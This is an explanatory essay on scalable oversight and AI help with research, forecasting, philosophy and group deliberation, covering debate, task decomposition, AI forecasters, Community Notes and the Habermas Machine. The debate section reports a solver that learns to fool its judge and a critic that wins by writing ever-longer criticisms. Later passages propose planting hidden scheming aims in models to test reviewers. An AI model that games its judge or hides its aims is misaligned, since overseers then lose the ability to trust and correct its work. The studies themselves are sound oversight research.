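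*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research with no score to improve. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model that analyses tables is working with unfamiliar data. They had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for each question. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

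Human reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, but they quickly abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no such signal would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections during the work but listed them among minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

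This is mildly good news about human judgement, since both reviewers were confident and could explain exactly what was wrong. But the reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and the papers were plainly poor. Someone judging a new proposal for aligning a superintelligence would have no finished answer of their own to compare it with, and the proposal might be well written but contain a single hidden mistake. Because neither paper was good, we also can't tell from this trial whether the AI reviewers could recognise good research or would reject every paper.

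There were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. Stronger models have appeared since, and their mistakes may be less obvious.

### Debate

Debate between two equally capable AI systems is supposed to help even a judge who doesn't know the subject, because a false answer should be harder to defend than a true one.

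In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people in several experiments. Each person chose between two statements about a little-known technology and rated their confidence. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended the statements over three rounds, each writing at most 100 words per round. They wrote simultaneously, so each could answer only the arguments the other had made in earlier rounds. The person read the debate and chose again.

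Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41% to 58%. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic, which would normally put the starting figure near 50%, so part of the gain may reflect an unusually low start. A single AI adviser didn't help, with accuracy going from 51% to 49%. The adviser defended the false statement half the time, so a participant who always believed the adviser would have been right half the time.

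Small groups judged most accurately. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers by a vote that gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%, which still left about a third of the answers wrong. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not raise accuracy further. Even individual judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right in only 75% of cases.

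When weaker AI judges replaced people, debate helped GPT-5.2, made no clear difference to most other models and significantly harmed a small one. In panels of seven copies of one model, outvoted judges gave up a correct answer 17% of the time and a wrong one 9% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time. This supports the worry about relying on many copies of the same reviewer.

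A less adversarial format than debate may suit some judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers resolved their disagreements step by step. This worked 6.3% better than debate for the weakest AI judges but slightly worse for stronger ones.

Developers could also use debate to train AI systems, which would put more pressure on the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and criticise its own solutions. A weaker AI judge read each solution and criticism and voted eight times on whether the answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes for its answer, and the critic's was the share against it.

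Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same with a critic. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the solver for answers that were actually correct.

The critic could fool the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, until the researchers limited their length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably have this result unless developers restrict the players. The researchers could see the problem because they had the correct answers. A team that trained a model to debate alignment proposals wouldn't have those answers, and would see only that the judge was increasingly convinced.

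People could also find it harder to judge this research as AI systems become more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison by Engels and colleagues of four kinds of oversight in games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Splitting up the work

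Task decomposition divides a hard judgement into smaller ones. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which an AI system states the overall question, divides it into parts and answers each part several times. If its answers to a part mostly agree, the system fills in that answer as a suggestion, which the person can change. The person answers the other parts. The system then either divides the unresolved parts again or combines everything into a final answer for the person to review.

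The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. Groups of three people using decomposition answered 64.5% of questions correctly, compared with 62.5% for groups without help. Groups with help were more accurate when the AI model was right, but on questions the model got wrong by itself, accuracy fell from 36.2% without help to 21.8% with it. This is serious for oversight because companies pay people to review AI work mainly to catch its mistakes.

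One likely reason is that the system left people too little to do. On one set of questions it filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers. The comparison wasn't a proper randomised trial. The raters were also recruited from an online platform, so alignment experts might do better. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that AI help stopped making a difference once raters had improved at their task, and suggests designing AI help that teaches raters.

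On 12.7% of all questions, groups without help were right and Claude Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew whether to believe the group or the model would have scored 78%, compared with 65% for the model alone. Shi and colleagues tried many automatic ways of choosing between them, mostly based on confidence, but on average these did no better than always using whichever source was more accurate overall.

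Safety assessments are harder to split up than these questions. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a person might still have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the new model. That could be nearly as hard as answering the original question, and somebody would then have to combine the answers. In the usual form of debate, a claim follows logically from its parts, so a judge can test it by examining one disputed step. But a safety assessment combines probabilities that may all depend on the same hidden assumption, and no existing method handles this well.

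### What would show that human judgement is good enough

A convincing test would use research whose correct conclusion somebody already knows. The institute's researchers suggest a test, similar to Chan and colleagues' planned sabotage, in which reviewers use AI help to look for errors that an AI system has hidden in a collection of papers. In a fuller version, one team could secretly train a hidden aim into some of several hundred models. AI systems would write a set of studies about each model, and the studies in some sets would share a flaw. Alignment researchers would then take as long as they liked to estimate the probability that each model was scheming.

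Human judgement would look adequate if those probabilities were calibrated and the researchers approved the safe models and rejected the others. They would have to do this even when the AI systems writing the studies had been trained specifically to convince them. They would also have to stay accurate as those systems became more capable than they are, because that is when companies plan to rely on their judgement.

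The planted aims would need to resemble those that might arise by accident, and nobody can fully guarantee that they do. The researchers would also have to catch about 300 scheming models in a row to be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than 1% of such models.

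## AI help with forecasting, strategy and philosophy

Researchers can grade an AI model's forecasts by waiting to see what happens, whereas to test reviewers of alignment work they have to plant flaws so that they know the right answer. If a model gives a 70% chance that a country will pass an AI law by June, everyone will know in July whether it did, and a few hundred such questions will show how far to trust its forecasts. Strategic advice is harder to grade because people see only what happened under the plan they chose, and philosophical arguments have no outcome to check. A good forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that the same model gives good strategic advice, and even weaker evidence that it is good at philosophy.

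### How AI forecasters work

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model inside scaffolding that makes it do research before it answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one of the best, built by Cassi AI. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent documents and discards any that are irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another analyses their reasoning and produces a final probability.

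Metaculus runs much simpler bots of its own. It gives a model a summary of the news and asks the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. It also tells the model that the world usually changes slowly. Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament was its first in which none of these bots reached the top ten.

For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's commercial forecaster how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave 7%, with 212 sources, in five minutes and for $8. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human expert estimated 5% to 10%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could be wrong for the same reason, and nobody can check the forecasts until 2040.

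The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who answers 50% scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, someone who believes the chance is 80% has an expected score of 0.16 if they say so, but 0.20 if they claim to be certain.

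Brier scores can be compared only on the same questions, because some questions are much easier than others. Tests on past events also need care, because a search can turn up an article that gives away the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* is sceptical of several early claims of human-level performance for this reason. In one of them, a model scored 0.0934 against a human crowd's 0.0952 on 177 questions, but only after the researchers had mathematically adjusted the model's probabilities. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that they did not adjust the crowd's, and that the model's original score was 0.0999.

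### How they compare with the best people

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. In the summer of 2025 the best bot had finished 25th, and in the next contest the best was eighth of 549, according to the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). The 2026 win surprised other forecasters, who in July had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning.

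A contest with about fifty questions leaves a lot to luck, and the best human forecasters don't necessarily enter. Metaculus ran a more careful comparison early in 2026, with ten professional forecasters and a team of leading bots answering the same 99 questions. The professionals won by 1.25 points, too little to rule out chance. They had won the previous comparison, in 2025, by 20 points. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

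ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. Some of its questions are generated automatically from data series such as share prices, and AI systems matched the superforecasters on these in May. Other questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and often require judgement about an unusual event. By July, Cassi's system had overtaken the typical superforecaster on those as well. Overall, the Forecasting Research Institute considers parity more likely than an AI lead. It last surveyed superforecasters in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It planned a new survey for autumn 2026.

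Progress has been faster than Metaculus (2026) expected in February, when it projected that AI systems might pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. It is less clear whether AI systems will become much better than these professionals. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that chance limits how well anyone can predict such events, and that people are already near that limit. AI systems are now level with people, which is consistent with this view, but also with AI systems still improving and happening to be level at the moment.

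AI forecasts would be useful even if they never became more accurate. A superforecaster's forecast can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, so an organisation can afford only a few. AI systems can also do research that people rarely have time for. For example, one of Preseen's agents read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a Metaculus Cup question, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). The article, written by a forecaster who works with Preseen, says such agents still sometimes misapply probability, trust their reasoning too much and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

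### Why short questions say little about long ones

Questions in the Metaculus Cup cover about four months, but much of the advice people want about AI concerns years or decades, and forecasts are less accurate over longer periods. According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were about as good at predicting events as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

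The methods may also stop working. Assuming that little will change is sensible when forecasting next month, but it could be the main mistake when forecasting twenty years ahead. The methods may already be failing for AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems (famous open questions in mathematics) that year. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Some experts think forecasters have underestimated AI for several years because of one shared error that will eventually correct itself. Others think forecasters' usual methods aren't suited to predicting AI progress.

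Forecasts of rare disasters are especially hard to score. Suppose the true chance of some AI disaster within ten years is 10%, and one forecaster says 10% while another says 1%. There is a 90% chance that no disaster happens and the forecaster who said 1% gets the better Brier score. It would take several hundred similar questions to show reliably who was right, which would mean thousands of years at one question per decade.

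Finnveden, writing for Forethought, suggests testing long-range forecasts with models trained only on old data. A model whose training data ended in 1990 could forecast the year 2000, and researchers could grade the forecast immediately. Forecasting companies already test their bots on recent past events, but this works properly only for events that happened after a model's training data ends.

Building a model trained only on old data would be hard. A single later edition of an encyclopedia in the training data could reveal who won an election, and the earlier the cutoff, the less text there is to learn from. The people choosing the forecasting questions would also know which events turned out to matter. Even a thousand questions about the 1990s would give less evidence than their number suggests, since many of the answers depend on a few events such as the collapse of the Soviet Union.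 Testing with these models could still show that a method that does well over four months fails over ten years.

### Strategy

A strategist needs to know what would happen under each available plan. This requires conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a serious AI accident if a government passes a safety law and the chance if it doesn't. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten reports that in 2026 experts at the institute still thought AI systems were worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasting.

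A correct conditional forecast can also mislead people about cause and effect. Governments may pass safety laws because accidents have already begun, so accidents could be more common in countries with such a law even if the law prevents some. A forecaster can try to isolate the law's effect by including other causes, but ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to work through but not for AI systems. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has published a test of how well it works.

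The institute tests this kind of reasoning with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, and replay it many times to measure that decision's effect. They can then compare an AI system's predictions with the results. The test could reveal whether AI systems confuse what causes an outcome with what merely accompanies it. But the game is far simpler than world politics, so accurate predictions wouldn't show that a system could advise a president.

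Companies sell strategic help without waiting for such tests. Mantic gives a large American company scenarios for how regulation of its industry might develop, and has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. In scenario planning, a team imagines several futures and asks how its plan would do in each. In a war game, people play the rival sides and respond to one another's moves. An AI system could write hundreds of scenarios, or play every side of a war game repeatedly with one decision changed. But the scenarios may all miss the same possibilities because the same model wrote them, and the results of a hundred war games might reflect the model's assumptions about governments more than how governments would actually behave.

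People can often check only some of the claims in a policy argument. In an essay for Forethought (2026), Avi Parrack argues that the United States has a large enough lead over China to slow its AI research, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power. He estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese rival might do research about 1.9 times as fast. An AI system could help check the ninefold figure against chip sales, and a company could partly test the speed estimate by giving similar teams different amounts of computing power. But the conclusion also depends heavily on how China would respond to an American slowdown, which nobody can test beforehand.

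Advice can also be hard to use when the forecast behind it is sound. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, enforced by verifying activity in data centres. They gave 1% and 2.2%. This made him uneasy because people in his movement had put a great deal of money and effort into getting such a treaty. He decided that the question was probably outside what AI forecasters are good at. He may be right, but people could dismiss any unwelcome forecast for that reason. A treaty with a 1% chance might also be worth pursuing if it would prevent a catastrophe, and neither figure measures how much a campaign would raise that chance.

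When a government makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, it can test an AI system's advice directly. If it has to choose which of 400 laboratories to inspect first, for example, it can follow the system's ranking in a random half of its regions and compare how many problems the inspectors find in each half. It can't run this kind of test on a decision it makes only once, such as whether to sign a particular treaty. For those decisions, it is safer to use AI to find options, check facts and argue against the preferred plan, and to leave people to judge the parts that no test covers.

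### Philosophy without an answer key

Wei Dai's worry about philosophical advice from AI starts with metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. People have made some progress in philosophy, but they have no method that guarantees more. Developers can train a model to play chess because the rules determine who won. To train one to reason well about ethics, they would need a way to tell better reasoning from worse, and philosophers don't agree on one. *What is "metaphilosophy" and how does it relate to AI safety?* describes Dai's concern that an AI system could hold a bad assumption about ethics or infinity and still have enough practical intelligence to cause a disaster.

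Dai proposes understanding philosophical progress well enough to write down a method and program it into an AI system, but nobody has such a method. A developer could instead train a model on philosophers' writing and reward answers that people approve of, but this could favour answers that merely satisfy them. Suppose someone worries about how much she owes future generations. An AI system might offer her a neat distinction that lets her stop worrying, or show her that two of her firmest beliefs conflict. She could learn more from the second answer, but she might well rate the first higher.

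*A moral Turing test* (2026) reports experiments in which people read justifications for moral and other choices, some written by people and some by language models. Participants correctly identified the source less than 75% of the time, and overall they did not agree more with one source than the other. This doesn't show that the models reason about morality as well as people do, because reasoning that people agree with may be wrong.

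Experts judge philosophy partly by who wrote it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks journals should reject AI-written submissions, partly because an expert's decision to write something is evidence that the view is worth considering. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI authorship is weaker evidence of this. An AI system might earn a reputation like an expert's by producing good philosophy for years, but people would still have to decide which of its work was good.

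Human philosophers have managed without a theory of metaphilosophy, which is an objection to Dai's view. But they have worked slowly, critics have had centuries to object, and nobody could impose a mistaken theory on the whole world. There may also be no single correct way to do philosophy. If so, people would have to choose which ways of reasoning they endorse, and they should probably do so before delegating philosophy to AI systems.

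Dai has since become more pessimistic. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, he argues that good alignment research seems to require a correct understanding of what values are. Philosophers don't have one, so he thinks the right attitude for now is uncertainty. This could cause trouble if, for example, a company wants its model to be firmly committed to particular values, while a philosophically competent model would keep re-examining whether those values were right. Dai had hoped for AI systems that were both aligned and good at philosophy, and he is unsure how much this argument should reduce that hope.

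### Grading AI philosophy and improving it

In 2024 the research group AI Impacts held an essay competition on how to automate wisdom and philosophy. Entrants to the 2026 *AI Philosophy Competition* could submit up to three essays written mainly by AI, with a report on how they produced each one. The judges, who include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, will announce the results at the end of January 2027. Their verdict will be the best evidence so far of whether AI can write philosophy that leading philosophers admire. But people guided the systems and chose what to submit, so much of a good essay's quality might come from the entrant.

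*Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?* describes a plan for a smaller test that is closer to a fair comparison. Three people trained in philosophy would each rank one AI-generated idea against three unfamiliar ideas from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. At one point, people betting on the result gave AI a 15% chance of success. But the judges would rank the ideas by how impressed they were, so a striking idea could rank above a true one.

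Several proposals try to give AI systems a better training signal than approval. Self-play worked for AlphaZero because every game ended with a clear result. Two copies of a model could argue about philosophy, but somebody would have to pick the winner, and Kenton and colleagues found that AI critics can learn to fool a judge. Finnveden suggests training models on feedback from experts such as superforecasters and policy analysts. This should help most in fields where past results make clear which experts to trust. In philosophy, it would mostly teach a model to reason as today's philosophers do. That might be an improvement, but it wouldn't show whether their methods were sound.

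Finnveden's proposed experiments on argument look more promising. Researchers could choose questions whose answers they know but their participants don't. An AI system would argue for the true answer to some people and a false one to others, using several styles of argument. The researchers would keep the styles that made true answers more persuasive than false ones. They might keep worked examples, for instance, and drop confident summaries. Forethought notes that what works in technical subjects may fail on vaguer and more political ones, so the experiments should include once-bitter disputes that evidence has since settled.

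Models trained only on old texts could help here too. Cotton-Barratt suggests taking one, such as Talkie, and finding out how to get it to rediscover more recent theoretical work. A method that led it to several later discoveries might also help a current model make new ones. For philosophy, researchers would first have to agree on which later ideas were progress.

### How far AI could shorten moral reflection

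Some philosophers have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity works out what it values before it makes irreversible choices. In 2018 Will MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. *How long is the long reflection?* (Torges, 2026) reports that by 2026 some thinkers took seriously the idea that weeks or months might be enough with AI. Torges thinks this confuses learning what is true, which AI can speed up enormously, with "becoming", or changing what one values and how one decides.

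Suppose an AI system accurately predicts that a man who wants revenge will give up that desire after years of reflection. Hearing this doesn't make him give it up now. He also has no obvious reason to let the prediction guide him, because a different way of reflecting might have led him to a different conclusion. Torges thinks such changes take experience and practice, on the timescale of a human life. Handing moral decisions to an AI system wouldn't avoid the problem, because people would first have to choose between a system that follows their present values and one that follows the values they might come to hold.

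Torges accepts that learning alone would be enough if there are moral truths and understanding them is overwhelmingly motivating. Most philosophical positions require something more, but his argument doesn't establish how long that must take. People sometimes change their values quickly after a bereavement or the birth of a child, and an AI system that introduced someone to unfamiliar lives and arguments might bring about such changes sooner.

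He compares the AI system's proper role to that of a mentor or friend. People would then have to tell good influence from manipulation. He thinks they would have to judge by how the system influenced them rather than by the outcome, because someone talked into new values would probably approve of the result either way.

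## Tools for reasoning and deciding together

In the early 2000s, many people in the United States thought the rules for allocating donated kidneys were unfair. Patients, doctors and other experts debated the trade-offs through many rounds of consultation, and the new rules won wide praise, but the process took 20 years. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* to explain why they want AI to speed up public deliberation. A government deciding how much risk AI companies may take would probably have much less time.

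Some tools help groups agree on what is true, and others help them agree on what to do. Agreement matters more in the second case, because how much risk is acceptable depends partly on what people are willing to accept, while whether a particular model is scheming does not.

### How Community Notes looks for agreement

Community Notes is the fact-checking system on the social network X, formerly Twitter. Users write short notes that correct a misleading post or add context, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. If X simply counted votes, the side with more raters could decide what everyone saw.

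To apply this rule, the system tries to predict how each person will rate each note, on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give the formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is how generous this rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is after allowing for everything else. The numbers f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints. Their product raises the prediction when both are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The system estimates these positions from who gives the same notes the same ratings, without any information about anyone's politics, and in practice the line closely matches left and right.

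The system chooses numbers that predict the real ratings closely, with a penalty for large numbers. The penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on the viewpoint numbers, so the system attributes a note's popularity to shared viewpoint as far as it can. X's basic rule is to show the note if i_n is still at least 0.40.

Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous (so i_u is 0), and raters on the left have a viewpoint of −1 and those on the right +1. Two notes each get 80 ratings from the left and 20 from the right, and 80 of the 100 raters find each note helpful. All the first note's supporters are on the left. The numbers that fit best are i_n = 0.2 and f_n = −0.5, which predict a rating of 1 from the left and 0 from the right. The second note has the support of 64 people on the left and 16 on the right, which is 80% of each side. Its best fit is i_n = 0.5 and f_n = 0. X would therefore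 show the second note and not the first, although they are equally popular. (This ignores the penalties, which hardly matter with 100 ratings.)

Some evidence suggests that this works better than counting votes. In a survey experiment, Twitter users who saw notes chosen by this method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than users who saw no note. Notes chosen by Twitter's earlier rule, which required 84% of raters to find a note helpful, reduced agreement by 22%. Wojcik and colleagues, who ran the survey, worked at Twitter. A later round found a smaller reduction of 26% for the new method.

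Placing viewpoints on a single line can miss important disagreements. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted the model to 213 million ratings and found a second line, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement on the second line and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. But a model with one line can't distinguish a note that nobody likes much from one that people who trust institutions like and others don't. Disputes about AI could easily be of this kind, since people on the same political side may differ over how far to trust an AI company.

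### AI systems that write the notes

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose Community Notes, while only people rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* had proposed this arrangement earlier that year. The news site Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that X's own AI writer was producing 52% of visible notes by June. They also report that the number of notes shown each day rose 86% in the year after AI writers arrived.

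It is harder to tell whether AI notes are better. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the think tank R Street Institute, found that X showed 18% of AI notes and 9% of human ones between September 2025 and March 2026, but people and AI systems often write about different posts. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared 1,614 notes by their own AI writer with human notes on the same posts. X showed a smaller share of the AI notes (13%) than of the human ones (18%).

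Li and Bakker think timing explains their result. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the human note usually came first and collected more ratings. The scoring system gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. Raters on the left, centre and right all rated the AI notes more favourably on average, though the difference was smallest on the right. This is good evidence that people across the political spectrum like AI notes, but weaker evidence that the notes are accurate, since a rater can approve a note without opening its sources.

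X's note writer is also optimized directly for approval. SpaceXAI trained one of the writer's models on data about which notes people had found helpful. Another predicts whether people will like a draft, and a third deletes notes whose first ratings are poor. This saves volunteers a lot of work, and the writer uses only 22% of all ratings. But rewarding approval can produce slop, as it can in alignment research. A note has to please people who disagree with each other, so flattering one side won't help it, but a mistake that both sides find plausible could still get through.

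The same company now runs the platform, maintains the scoring system and writes most of the visible notes. Miller and colleagues partly address this concern by publishing the AI writer's code and holding it to the same rules as other AI writers. But half of the visible notes could still share the blind spots of the writer's models.

### The Habermas Machine

Community Notes chooses among texts already written, while Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes a new statement that a whole group might accept. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

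A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each person privately writes a short opinion. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, based on that member's opinion, and the system combines the predicted rankings as if counting votes in an election. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements, and the members vote again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

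The voting rule prevents nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote. The system also counts rankings, not strength of feeling, so people gain less by exaggerating how much they dislike an option.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). They recruited most participants through an online platform and assembled a demographically representative sample for a virtual citizens' assembly. To compare the system with human mediators, they randomly chose one member of each of 75 groups (439 people in all) to write statements too. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time.

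That is a modest advantage over people who had some training and a cash incentive but weren't professional mediators. The AI's statements were also about 20% longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, but not significantly fairer as summaries of the group's opinions.

The researchers measured division by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's. A group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60 points, and an evenly split group scores 0. Groups that used the AI mediator moved towards a common position, while groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not. Support for the majority's position grew, but the revised statements gave minority views more weight than the minority's share of the group.

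These results don't show that the groups reached better decisions, because the questions had no right answers. Researchers could test that by choosing a case whose answer they know and giving each group member a different piece of the evidence. If groups with the AI mediator found the answer more often than groups with a human mediator, the system would be helping people pool what they know as well as reach agreement.

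Some critics doubt that agreement should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an objection by Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. A group deciding whether to pause a training run might learn more from a clear account of where its members disagree than from a statement they can all sign.

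### Mapping opinions with Polis

In Polis, participants write short statements and vote on whether they agree with other people's. The software groups people who vote alike, then shows which statements divide the groups and which ones every group supports.

One simple way to find statements with broad support is to multiply together the shares of each group that agree. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. If 95% of one and 35% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.33. If 65% of both groups agree, it scores 0.42, although the total number of supporters is the same. Like Community Notes, this method favours support from every group over a large majority in one group.

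The best-known use of Polis was in Taiwan in 2015, during a public consultation on Uber. Participants split into camps for and against the company, but both camps agreed on some conditions, such as insurance for passengers, and the government drew on the results when it wrote new rules. Officials also heard from Uber and the taxi industry, so it is hard to know how much Polis changed the outcome.

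Polis relies on votes and makes little use of the reasons people give. Researchers have used language models, which can process those reasons, to summarise discussions on such platforms. Fish and colleagues have developed a way to choose a set of statements that represents a population's opinions proportionally, so that a large minority's views get their own statements instead of being merged into a vague compromise.

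*Habermolt* (2026) points out that however much AI speeds up the mediator, people still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. It explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would remove the demand on people's time, but it would also come close to decision handoff, since people could be bound by a conclusion whose reasons they had never considered.

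### Which of Forethought's designs exist

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five tools that would help the public work out what to trust. The first would put something like Community Notes on every web page. AI systems already write such notes on X, and Forethought estimates that checking a short post would cost between 1 and 10 cents. On X, people's ratings determine which notes appear. Forethought proposes having an AI system predict which notes people will find helpful, so that notes could appear sooner, and using people's ratings to correct the system.

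Another tool would underline misleading rhetoric as people read. Early versions of the analysis exist, but nobody has built them into a smooth reading experience, and analyzing an hour's reading might cost from one dollar to hundreds of dollars. There are also early prototypes of a tool that checks how often a public figure's past claims and predictions were right.

Forethought also wants tests of how honest and unbiased AI systems are. In one, a tester would give a system the same scenario twice, changing only the company involved. If the system's advice was more favorable when the company was its own developer, an official would know to be careful about asking it how to regulate that developer.

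The most ambitious design would trace any claim back to its evidence. Oly Sourbut of the Future of Life Foundation has proposed something similar. The system would break documents into individual claims, follow each claim's citations to the original data, and estimate how reliable each step is. It would also look for sources that cite only each other. A shared database would store the results so nobody would have to repeat the work.

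Somebody assessing an AI model's safety could use the system to check whether several reassuring reports all relied on one experiment. The system would probably miss an assumption that the reports shared but never stated, because it would have no citation to follow.

At the end of 2025, Forethought saw no obvious technical obstacle to building this, but it suggested only parts and starting points, such as re-indexing Wikipedia. It also warned that errors could build up as AI systems check one another's output. If a system judged each step correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all ten steps of a chain right only about 60% of the time.

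### When agreement is wrong

People who disagree about politics can still hold the same mistaken belief. For example, if a note had repeated top forecasters' doubts that AI would solve a Millennium Problem in 2026, people on every side might well have supported it until OpenAI announced its solution.

Requiring agreement can also hide an accurate note that one side dislikes. X then shows no note, and readers may assume the post is fine. Miller and colleagues report that researchers who checked a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines found 97% of them entirely accurate. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many accurate notes never appeared. Note writers also have far more authoritative sources to cite on vaccines than they would on whether an AI company's safety tests were adequate.

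Agreement is most useful as a check on bias. If people who distrust each other accept the same account of an experiment, the account probably isn't propaganda for either side, but someone still has to check whether the experiment was sound.

### Whether people would use the tools

Forethought accepts that most people won't go looking for these tools, even though the tools become more valuable as more people use them. In a study described in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), people were also less willing to join a deliberation if AI would be involved, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Participants didn't get to try such a system, and some might have changed their minds if they had.

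Community Notes has more than a million raters, but R Street Institute found that most notes never get enough ratings for a verdict. Adding AI writers can make this worse by giving volunteers more to read, so X limits how many notes each AI writer can submit.

Forethought suggests building the tools into products people already use, or giving them to experts whose work reaches everyone else. Hardly anyone looks at weather satellite data, for example, but millions of people get better forecasts because of it. Tools for decisions about AI may need even fewer users. A tool that let a few dozen officials and company directors trace a safety claim to its evidence might matter more than a browser extension with a million users.

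### Coordination that harms other people

Groups can also organise to defeat a system that looks for agreement. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel owner who asked more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on X as unhelpful. X had been showing the note but withdrew it about a day later. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign was responsible. The magazine's researchers found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another.

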